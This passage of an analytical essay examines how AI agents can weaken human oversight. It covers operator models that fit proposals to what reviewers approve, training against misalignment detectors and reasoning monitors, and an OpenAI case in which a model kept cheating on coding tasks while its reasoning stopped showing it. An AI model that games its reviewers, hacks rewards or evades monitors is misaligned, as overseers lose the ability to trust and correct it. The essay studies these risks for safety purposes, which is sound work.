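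A good operator model could also hide her loss of skill, much as the autopilot hid the failing engine by compensating for it. If the agent decides as she would have, the servers will seem to be run by an experienced engineer even after she has forgotten how to run them. Once she stops making routine decisions, the model can no longer learn from them, so it may keep making the decisions she would have made five years ago.

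But forecasting could also help her keep her skills. The agent could hand back ten routine steps a week and record its forecasts without showing them to her. If her answers began to differ from the forecasts, she could investigate whether she had changed her mind or no longer knew the servers as well. With a fixed rule for sharing work, she could get practice but no sign that her judgement had changed.

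### When the forecast is the suggestion

In predictive text, the person uses the forecast itself. A phone suggests a likely next word, or an email program offers a few complete answers, known as smart replies. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, describes how designers depart from the pure forecast. An early version of Google's Smart Reply most often suggested "I love you", regardless of whether the message came from a spouse or a boss. Google added filters for emotional statements and rules to vary the options, such as forcing in a negative reply when all the suggestions were positive.

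Wenker argues that people who use smart replies may have less control over what they write than it seems, even though they can ignore or edit the suggestions. They may be in a hurry, trust the software too much, or settle on an idea they wouldn't have had without seeing it. He tested this with an online experiment and concluded that suggestions affect both what people write and what they do. He also found that suggestions can add to a person's agency and take some of it away at the same time.

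Predictive text seems to affect people's wording, but unevenly. In 2020, Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos compared picture captions that people wrote with and without it. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted. The evidence on tone is weaker. Wenker cites a laboratory experiment in which messages written with smart replies contained only marginally more positive words, and another study in which writers often toned down suggestions that were too cheerful.

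Suggestions can also change opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They tended to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted in the same direction. Later experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci found similar shifts on other issues. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning them about the bias didn't prevent the effect.

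These experiments on opinion are evidence about steering what people write more than about predicting it, because the researchers chose which view the assistant would argue for, regardless of what the writer already thought. A program designed only to predict what someone will write doesn't promote a chosen view, but it can still strengthen the habits it predicts.

Suppose that, left to herself, the engineer would accept 60% of meeting invitations. Her email program forecasts "yes" as the likelier answer and suggests it every time. If she taps the suggestion without thinking in 30% of cases and decides for herself in the rest, the share she accepts becomes

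0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

The forecast is now right 72% of the time instead of 60%, although the program has learned nothing new about what she wants. This is a self-fulfilling prediction. If the company lets the program answer by itself once it is right at least 70% of the time, the program's own suggestions will have pushed it past that threshold.

Something similar could happen to the engineer's reasons. Suppose the company asks her to explain each approval in a sentence, and to save time the agent suggests one it predicts she would write. After a year, the log may be full of explanations she accepted but didn't think of. A colleague who read it to find out how she makes decisions would partly be learning how the agent predicted she would explain them.

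### Handing over personal decisions

People also ask AI assistants to decide what they should say or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed both Sharma and McCain at the time. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these.

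One version of Claude first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Potential problem | Example of a severe case | Severe cases, as a share of all conversations | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
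|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes harm in both moderate and severe cases. In the clearest examples of distorted actions, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

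These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

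The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% on software development. The low figure for software may not reassure the engineer, because the study wasn't looking for lost technical skill. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. By their definition, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. That seems right for most travellers, but it is less reassuring for a ship's officer who has to take over when the GPS fails, and the engineer's position is much closer to the officer's.

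Operator models may contribute to these patterns through training. Developers often train an assistant using a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, sometimes ranked replies with greater potential to disempower users above those with less. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also got more thumbs-ups than average. Similarly, in simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots trained on approval learned to tell users what pleased them. But the ratings can't show that training caused the problems, and some people may want to be told what to do.

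Moderate and severe cases also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. That could mean people were relying on Claude more, or that different people were leaving ratings.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that a whole society could lose control in a similar way, through what they call gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system rebels. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems outcompete people at more and more kinds of work, including making culture. People then play a smaller part in the economy and other institutions, and lose their ability to keep those institutions in line with human values.

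The argument depends on institutions serving people partly because the institutions need them. A company that can't run its servers without engineers has to listen when they threaten to leave. If AI agents do all the work, the engineers can still complain, but the company loses little by ignoring them. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might likewise have less reason to listen to them.

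Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI. For example, one hosting company's engineers might read every proposed step, while a competitor's engineers approve nearly everything at a glance. If the competitor is cheaper and rarely fails, it will win customers. The first company may then have to copy it, even if all its engineers and managers would prefer to keep reading every step.

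One can object that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so they could order their AI systems to stop or pass laws against what they disliked. A defender of the argument can reply that any owner who stopped alone would fall behind her competitors. A law could bind everyone, but citizens could pass one only if they noticed the problem in time and still had enough influence. They might also be relying on the same AI systems to detect problems.

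This reply is stronger when competition is unregulated. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and a law can require every competitor to include one. The law would have to require more than a person's presence, since an engineer can be present and still approve everything at a glance. The conversations with Claude don't settle the dispute, because they show what individuals hand over to an assistant, not how institutions respond when they no longer need people.

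Forecasting could speed up this loss of control by making it seem unnecessary to consult people. A company that can predict its customers' complaints can fix the problems before anyone complains, and it has a reason to do so as long as it needs their money. If it stopped needing their money, its forecasts could be just as accurate, but it would have much less reason to act on them.

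## Can an operator check a system that knows what the operator will approve?

An engineer who has kept all her skills and reads every proposal may still have trouble checking her agent's work, because the agent has learned which steps she approves. The company treats her approval as a sign that a step is sound. If the agent now fits its proposals to her taste as well as to what the servers require, her approval is weaker evidence than it was at the start, even though she is just as careful.

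In 2019, Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the AI safety institute MIRI, made a general version of this argument in the post *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge it, such as approving whatever looks good after thinking for a limited time. A human model, in their sense, represents those procedures. A system that relies on one may produce things that people approve of but wouldn't want if they understood them better.

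### A transit system for a new city

Their example is an AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. The developers aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on data about stranger ones. Its designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The developers have to decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

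Kumar and Garrabrant think they should trust a system's transit designs more if the system has no model of the people judging them. A system with such a model will probably produce designs that are partly good transit and partly good at winning approval. Where the two conflict, the designs will likely favour approval, because the reviewers have only their own judgement and no separate measure of how well a design serves the city.

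A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system produces 1,000 designs, 100 of them good, and a reviewer approves 90 of the good ones. If the system has no model of her, the flaws in its bad designs are unrelated to what she tends to miss, and she approves 45 of the 900 bad designs. If training has fitted the system to her judgement, its bad designs mostly have flaws she doesn't notice, and she approves 540 of them.

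| | No model of the reviewer | Fitted to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs she approves | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad designs she approves | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Share of approved designs that are good | 67% | 14% |

The reviewer has the same standards in both columns. Before she looks at a design, the odds that it is good are 1 to 9. If the system has no model of her, she is 18 times as likely to approve a good design as a bad one, so her approval raises the odds to 2 to 1. If the system models her judgement closely, she is only 1.5 times as likely to approve a good design, so her approval raises the odds to 1 to 6.

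A system that can predict how far passengers will walk and what will confuse them at a station could also design better transit. That would make the reviewer's approval a more reliable sign of a good design, but the designs would have to improve a great deal for it to be as reliable as it was without the model. If she still approved 60% of bad designs, 571 of the 1,000 designs would have to be good.

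The city could also add an independent check, meaning a test that the system was not fitted to pass. Suppose it runs the 630 approved designs through a traffic simulation that passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, however convincing they look. The simulation would pass 81 good designs and 54 bad ones, so 60% of the remaining designs would be good. This works only if the simulation can detect flaws that the reviewer misses. If she chose its assumptions about rush hour, it may well miss the same ones.

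### What the output and the check have in common

Kumar and Garrabrant explain the problem using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose half of all reviewers are impressed by a detailed cost table and half by a clear map, and neither has anything to do with a design's quality. A system that knows nothing about its reviewer includes one or the other at random, so its output shares no information with her taste. If it knows her taste and caters to it, its output and her taste share one bit. If it guesses her taste correctly 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits.

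Having information in common isn't always bad. If the system and the reviewer both understand buses, its designs will tend to match her judgement because both depend on what makes a good bus route. The harm comes from information about what pleases her *apart from* quality, since this makes her approval less informative about quality. If *Q* is whether a design is good and *A* is whether she approves it, their mutual information is

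*I*(*Q*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*q*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*q*, *a*) / (*p*(*q*) *p*(*a*))]

where the sum covers all four combinations of good or bad with approved or rejected. In the transit example, a perfect reviewer would provide 0.47 bits about whether a design is good. The actual reviewer provides 0.27 bits when the system has no model of her, and 0.03 when training has fitted the system to her.

A steering system searches for the presentation most likely to win approval. A system can also come to suit its reviewer without anyone intending it, because its training rewarded what she approved.

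### Training on a test and holding it back

Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem. When a reviewer rejects a strange design, the developers change the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may have a version whose flaws she doesn't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimisation, and accept that it also favours designs that fool the reviewer. But they consider it much weaker than "in-loop" optimisation, in which the system itself uses a model of her judgement to produce its output, because in-loop optimisation happens far more often.

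A rough calculation supports their argument. A yes or no contains at most one bit of information, so if the developers learn only the verdict from each review, 20 reviews give them at most 20 bits about what the reviewer likes. The engineer's agent has learned from several thousand verdicts. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the agent to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. As her score rises, it becomes a worse measure of her knowledge of the subject.

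*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) works through a similar comparison. Suppose developers have many ideas for training an AI system, but only one in ten produces an aligned system. They have a test that passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If they use the test only after training and discard every system that fails, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned systems out of 1,000 will pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

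If the developers instead penalise a system during training for failing the test, MacDermott thinks the chance is probably about 10%, the same as if they had no test. This assumes that a very small change can turn a misaligned system that fails the test into a misaligned one that passes, in which case training is likely to find that change. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. If you stop strangers in the street, someone who can translate it probably speaks French, but if you first put up a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation, people who don't speak French will look it up.

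The 50% figure depends on sampling training ideas at random. Real developers use earlier test results to choose what to try next, which gradually fits their systems to the test. MacDermott acknowledges this but says that in practice it causes much less trouble than training on the test directly. A commenter points out that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, every system that passes is misaligned, and more attempts only produce more misaligned systems that pass. The benefit also shrinks if the test is poor. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

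Developers can't hold back every check, because they need something to train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are better used in training and others better held back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, noting that developers already train assistants on whether their answers look good to a human or AI judge, and it considers the results fairly encouraging so far. But training on approval can also raise approval of wrong answers, as happened in Williams and colleagues' study, where simulated users gave good ratings to false claims about bookings.

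The post also cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model to satisfy a monitor that read its reasoning. The model kept cheating on coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer made the cheating obvious. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models' reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. The two findings are compatible if that training didn't reward models for satisfying the monitor. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that its models had difficulty controlling what their reasoning contained (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). For now, this makes a model's reasoning a more independent check than its finished answer, though that could change with newer models.

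Developers treat the loss of independence as a practical risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on contamination and "Goodharting". Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

### Errors, manipulation and the cost of ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant also give ordinary programming mistakes as a reason for caution about human models. They think the worst results of such mistakes depend on what the system knows about people. An error such as the wrong plus or minus sign in Carey's example could reverse a system's goal. A puzzle-solving system with a reversed goal would presumably solve puzzles badly, but a system that had learned what people value might work against those values.

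They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. Such a model helps the system predict which mistakes people will make and how they will react to its actions. Even a system with good aims could become a target, because an outsider who knew it cared about people's values could threaten those values to influence it. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain a part that pursues goals of its own.

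They accept that avoiding human models would be difficult. A system that knew nothing about people might prove theorems or manufacture materials atom by atom, but it is unclear how anyone would use those abilities to bring about a good future. People would have to specify each task completely, and written specifications usually leave out things people care about. Most tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit system is designed to carry passengers, and even an abstract puzzle provides some evidence about its designer. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to do many tasks, in which case developers who avoided it would fall behind.

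Kumar and Garrabrant didn't claim that their argument was decisive. They asked for more practical research on systems without human models, which they thought other researchers were neglecting. They also recommended that developers decide early whether to build human models, because these seem worth building either very well or not at all.

### What oversight teaches a system

In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who was much more hopeful about oversight. Shah suggested that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task. A system that answers physics questions needs little information about people, even if people train it, while a system that sells things needs a great deal.

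Garrabrant replied that it also matters what people oversee. They can judge a system's results alone, such as whether a predicted measurement was correct, or they can judge how it reached those results, by rewarding reasoning they find sensible. Judging the reasoning puts much more information about people into the system, because there may be no way to define "sensible" without human judgement. Shah accepted the point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before. Using deliberately made-up figures, he said that judging the reasoning might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but increase what a marketing system learns about them by only 1%.

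This creates a problem for anyone who wants to avoid human models for safety. If people stop judging a system's reasoning, the system has to learn to reason by trial and error, and may come to reason in ways nobody understands. The transit reviewer would then have more independent evidence about whether the designs were good, but less idea how the system arrived at them. If people do judge its reasoning, they might catch a dangerous plan early, but the system learns more about what they want to see.

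Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater, and argued for working on both. His main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He now thought researchers might eventually be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He was far less hopeful that they could tell whether it was trying to help people or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. Garrabrant said the right concept for enforcing it might not exist yet, and he did not propose measuring mutual information, which nobody can compute for a system like this.

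Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to detect in a system that models people. But he thought a system without human models was unlikely to do enough useful work, and guessed that the approach based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He thought a system only somewhat more capable than people might be safer if it didn't understand them, because it couldn't plan around their reactions. But he doubted that a much more capable system would stay ignorant of people. If it sought more resources, it could learn about them quickly, and nobody would have trained it to take their wishes into account. Shah still favoured using AI for work such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, so that systems would need to know less about people without giving up oversight.

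### Limiting what a system knows about its evaluators

The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which describes what people want, how they reason and what persuades them. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial world. Post-training seems to make assistants slightly worse at forecasting people's choices, but it also trains them to give answers that people approve of. Developers can therefore no longer keep these systems ignorant of people in general, but they could still withhold information about the particular people and tests that check them.

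A 2023 post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposed removing research on AI safety and machine learning from training data to prevent a future system from accurately predicting its developers' countermeasures. It described exact test procedures as too sensitive to show even to trusted AI assistants. The post acknowledged that removing this research would make AI systems less useful for safety research, which many developers want them to help with. One can also object that a system may be less able to recognise and correct a kind of cheating it has never read about.

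Later experiments show that filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model, though they tested knowledge of weapons rather than of evaluators. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. This reduced a model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, without damaging its useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use such information when it was supplied with a request, for example through a search tool.

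In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that misbehave. They filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. For some models, they added millions of artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well. Many of these documents described scenarios from the test, but the researchers wrote none for one set of questions.

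| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the right information helped much more than removing information did. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, later said they hadn't made filtering a central recommendation because its benefit was modest. The result seems to count against Kumar and Garrabrant's approach, since the best models had been trained on the most text about how people want an AI system to behave.

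Their argument is also a reason to treat this result with care. The models improved on the held-back questions, which are a partly independent check, and this suggests that they hadn't just memorised answers. But both sets of questions have the same form, and a model could do well on either by learning which answer people approve of. According to Tice and colleagues, the questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A more independent test would be to give the model a long task and examine what it did.

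Filtering would do little for the engineer, because her agent learned what she approves from its own log. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem with the argument that a system can't deceive its developers because it knows too little about its situation. The reviewers point out that the system may get the missing information from its surroundings, and that single-session tests don't detect what it learns over many sessions or stores in memory. Public information also keeps growing. O'Brien notes that, without filtering, future models will read detailed accounts of how AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face, though he says it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model.

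A model can also affect a test's result by recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on whether developers can prevent it is still at an early stage. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models can think about a test in several ways, with different effects on their behaviour, so a test isn't reliably more trustworthy when models mention being tested less often.

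### Making the check harder to please

An operator can also make a check more independent by changing the method of checking. If a computer program verifies a mathematical proof line by line, the system that wrote the proof can't use its knowledge of people to get an invalid step accepted. A person still has to make sure that the theorem is the one she wanted to prove. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest a similar approach, in which developers could replace the human judge in some training methods with an independent algorithm.

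The engineer could do this for some of her agent's work. Suppose it proposes to delete 40 old backups as "routine cleanup". Before she approves, a colleague could copy the backups that would remain to a separate machine and try to restore the customers' records from them. The agent's wording and what she usually approves won't affect the result. The test won't show whether an auditor might need the old backups next year, so she still has to judge that herself.

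The test would lose some of its value if the company rewarded the agent for passing it, because the agent might then learn to preserve whatever the colleague usually restores and neglect the rest. The company could reduce this risk by choosing the records at random each time and keeping the results out of the agent's training, though it would give up some data that might have made the agent better at managing backups. It could also measure whether its checks are independent by training a copy of the agent on one check and seeing how much worse the others become at catching the copy's mistakes.

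## Is doing what the operator intends enough to protect the operator's agency?

Suppose the engineer's agent passes every independent check for years because it tries to do what she intends. AI safety researchers call such a system intent-aligned. It might seem that such an agent couldn't reduce her agency, since it only carries out what she decides.

One philosophical account of control supports this view. In a 2018 article, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts.

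For example, the engineer might want the agent to delete old backups to save space, but not when an audit is coming. If the agent stops deleting them when it learns of an audit, it is tracking her reasons, even if she is on holiday. An agent that needs her approval for every deletion may still fail to track them if she clicks "approve" without reading.

A programmer could write the rule about audits into the software, but nobody can list in advance everything that might count for or against a step on a company's servers. An agent doing open-ended work therefore has to infer many of the engineer's reasons from what she has said and done. An operator model is whatever lets it do this. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, her control over such an agent depends on its having some operator model, and avoiding human models, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggested, would reduce that control.

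Predicting what the operator will approve is not enough to track her reasons. The late hour makes her approve almost everything at ten to six, but it is a cause of her approval, not a reason for it.

### Intentions that the system helped to form

Mitelut and colleagues argue that a person can lose out even if a system serves her intentions perfectly, because the system may have helped to form them. They object to the usual picture of alignment, in which a person's intentions influence the AI system but the system never influences her intentions. The forum essay *Agency engineering* gives the example of a system that is asked to cure cancer and, while working on a cure, might change what people regard as an acceptable solution. They would then find it hard to tell whether they had accepted the solution because it was good or because their standards had changed.

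This much seems right, and experiments on steering support it. But Mitelut and colleagues make a stronger claim, which is that intent-aligned systems will tend to reduce people's agency "by design rather than accident". By agency they mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve the one chosen, an idea they take partly from Philip Pettit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

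1. An intent-aligned system picks the action that it expects a person to judge best, given what she intends.
2. Simple, predictable intentions are easier to satisfy than complicated ones.
3. So a system can do better over time by making people's intentions simpler.
4. Nothing in the system's objective counts against doing so.
5. So the system will come to favour simpler and more predictable people, even if it never deceives anyone or seeks power for itself.

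The third step also assumes that training rewards the agent for the engineer's approval over a long period, as in the earlier cases of preference shift. An agent without that incentive might still change her by accident, but there would be no reason to expect the change to be towards simplicity.

Mitelut and colleagues also criticize intent alignment for leaving the person responsible for noticing harm. The system looks for actions she will accept, so if an action would gradually narrow her choices, she has to notice and object. The engineer can judge whether a backup plan is sound, but not easily how five years of accepting such plans will affect her. If she doesn't object, an agent that learns from her judgements has no sign that anything is wrong.

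A commenter on *Agency engineering* objects that a truly aligned system wouldn't reshape anyone's intentions, and that the danger is people mistaking an "almost aligned" system for a truly aligned one. The essay's author answers that intentions always depend on society, and that nobody understands how they form well enough to specify which influences count as interference. That makes a truly aligned system hard to build, but it doesn't show that such a system would harm anyone.

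The engineer can also have intentions about her own intentions, such as not becoming someone who approves everything at a glance. An agent that respects all her intentions then has to avoid making her into that person. Mitelut and colleagues say they would accept this version of intent alignment, provided that developers explicitly task the system with preserving people's long-term agency. So the disagreement is partly about whether developers can leave that task implicit. There is a good case for making it explicit, because the engineer may never have thought about how the agent is affecting her, and so may have no intention about it for the agent to follow.

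### Four equal options and a small nudge

To show how choices might narrow, Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations in which a person repeatedly picks one of four actions. In the first, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is therefore worth 1 on average, and the person picks among them at random. An AI system watches 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate *V* of what each action is worth. When an action pays *r*, the estimate changes to

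*V* + 0.1(*r* − *V*)

The system ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person had no preference among them. The differences come from how the system updates its estimates. Suppose its estimate for the riskiest action is close to 0 when the action yields 100. The estimate jumps to about 10, then shrinks by a tenth each time the action yields nothing, falling below 1 after 22 failures. Since the action succeeds only once in 100 tries on average, its estimate is too low most of the time. A system that reported the four actions as roughly equal would avoid this bias, and Mitelut and colleagues agree that fixes exist.

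In the second simulation, the value the person places on each action drifts at random, and no AI system is involved. Over 10,000 steps, she keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. The third simulation adds a system that recommends the action it estimates is best, and each recommendation slightly raises the value she places on that action. This effect is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but by the end she chooses one action almost every time.

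A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. If the random pushes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, most of them cancel out, and 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 58. If 10,000 nudges of 1/200 all go the same way, they move it by 50. After only 100 steps, the figures would be about 6 and 0.5. The effect therefore depends on the system recommending the same thing many times, which an agent that works with one person for years could easily do.

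The narrowing was weaker when the system knew only the person's original values and couldn't update them. It was also weaker when the researchers put a fixed limit on how far the system could move a value, a result they call trivial.

In these simulations, a truthful system with no aims of its own narrows someone's choices just by making recommendations that change what she values. But the researchers built this effect on her values into the model. The system didn't discover that it could influence the person, and it wasn't rewarded for making her predictable, so the simulations don't test the claim that optimisers will learn to favour simpler people. They also leave out anything that might widen her choices again, such as boredom or a friend with different tastes.

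How much this person has lost is also unclear. The four actions were initially equally good, and she got more total reward with the system than without it. If the engineer settles on one of four equally good backup schedules, she may be glad to stop thinking about it. The loss would matter more if the schedule stopped working and she no longer considered the other three, or if she valued variety. But if she valued variety, a system that followed all her intentions would have varied its recommendations.

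### A penalty that doesn't apply to a total loss

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems maximise the sum of two terms, one for how well an action fits what the person intends and one for its effect on agency. To calculate the second term, they give each of her goals a value that reflects both how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Simply adding up these values would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another, which they want to prevent. So they multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty weight, ζ. If *v*ᵢ is the value of goal *i* before the action and *w*ᵢ is its value afterwards, the agency score for one person is

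Σ *U*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *U*ᵢ = 1 if *w*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ, and *U*ᵢ = ζ otherwise

Suppose the engineer has two goals worth 5 each, getting updates done quickly and being able to run the servers herself. Handing all the updates to her agent would raise the first to 12 and reduce the second to 0. The score is then 12 + ζ × 0 = 12 for any weight ζ. Doing nothing scores 10, so the formula ranks the trade it was supposed to prevent above doing nothing.

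With a harsher penalty, the system can score higher by destroying her ability to run the servers than by leaving her with a little of it. For example, if ζ is −10 and the second goal falls to 1 instead of 0, the score is 12 − 10 = 2.

Penalising the size of the drop repairs both faults:

Σ [*w*ᵢ − λ × max(*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ, 0)]

Here λ sets how much each unit of loss counts.

| Effect on the two goals | Values afterwards | Original score, ζ = 0.5 | Original score, ζ = −10 | Repaired score, λ = 1 |
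|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One rises, the other nearly disappears | 12 and 1 | 12.5 | 2 | 9 |
| One rises, the other disappears | 12 and 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

With the repaired formula, handing over all the updates scores 12 − 5λ, which is worse than doing nothing whenever λ is above 0.4. A big enough gain can still outweigh a loss of agency. If λ is 1 and the first goal rises to 16, the score is 11, which is better than doing nothing. Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for the possibility that no economic gain could justify some losses of agency. A system would need a fixed limit to rule out those losses, like the one in their last simulation. As a practical starting point, they suggest checking proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

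The repaired formula also counts a finished goal as a loss. Once the engineer has moved the company off its old servers, that goal no longer has any value to her. Choosing one supplier also closes off the others, so a system with a large λ might discourage her from finishing or deciding anything. The full proposal adds up the scores of everyone an action might affect, and Mitelut and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate this exactly. Even for one person, the system needs a very detailed operator model to estimate what each of her goals is worth and how its actions would change that.

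### Helping without knowing the goal

Empowerment is a measure of agency that doesn't require a system to know what a person's goals are. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train assistants. If *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the situation it leads to, a person's empowerment is

max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*I* is mutual information, the same measure that Kumar and Garrabrant apply to a system's output and its reviewer's taste. Here it measures how much we can learn from her actions about where she will end up. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, including ways she never would. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can bring about.

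Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. If we count the corridor as one of the places where she can end up, the values are:

| Open doors | Places she can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 2 | 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
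| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

A robot that tried to guess the operator's goal might open only door B when she wanted to go through door C. A robot that maximised her empowerment would open both and let her choose. If the doors instead took her to a random room regardless of what she did, her empowerment would be zero, even though she could end up in many different places.

In a simulation by Du and colleagues, blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid and an assistant could move them. An assistant that chose between two possible goals always got the person to the true goal when it was one of the two, in an average of 2.6 steps. When neither was the true goal, it succeeded only 55% of the time. Sometimes it put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, though it took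 longer, at 4.8 steps.

They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a reward for empowerment. Calculating empowerment during the game would have taken too long, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's position varied after random moves. Players also rated their control higher with the copilot rewarded for empowerment, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

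In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure *effective* empowerment, the mutual information between what a person actually tends to do and what happens later. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, their assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for one that tried to infer its partner's aims and 69 for one that moved at random. The partner was a program trained to imitate people, and no real people took part.

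They also prove that, under some assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a certain level of success in getting what she wants. One assumption is that she is equally likely to want any possible outcome. The engineer isn't, since she wants working servers far more often than wiped ones. The guarantee is also an average over all the goals someone might have, so it doesn't rule out a bad result for the goal she has.

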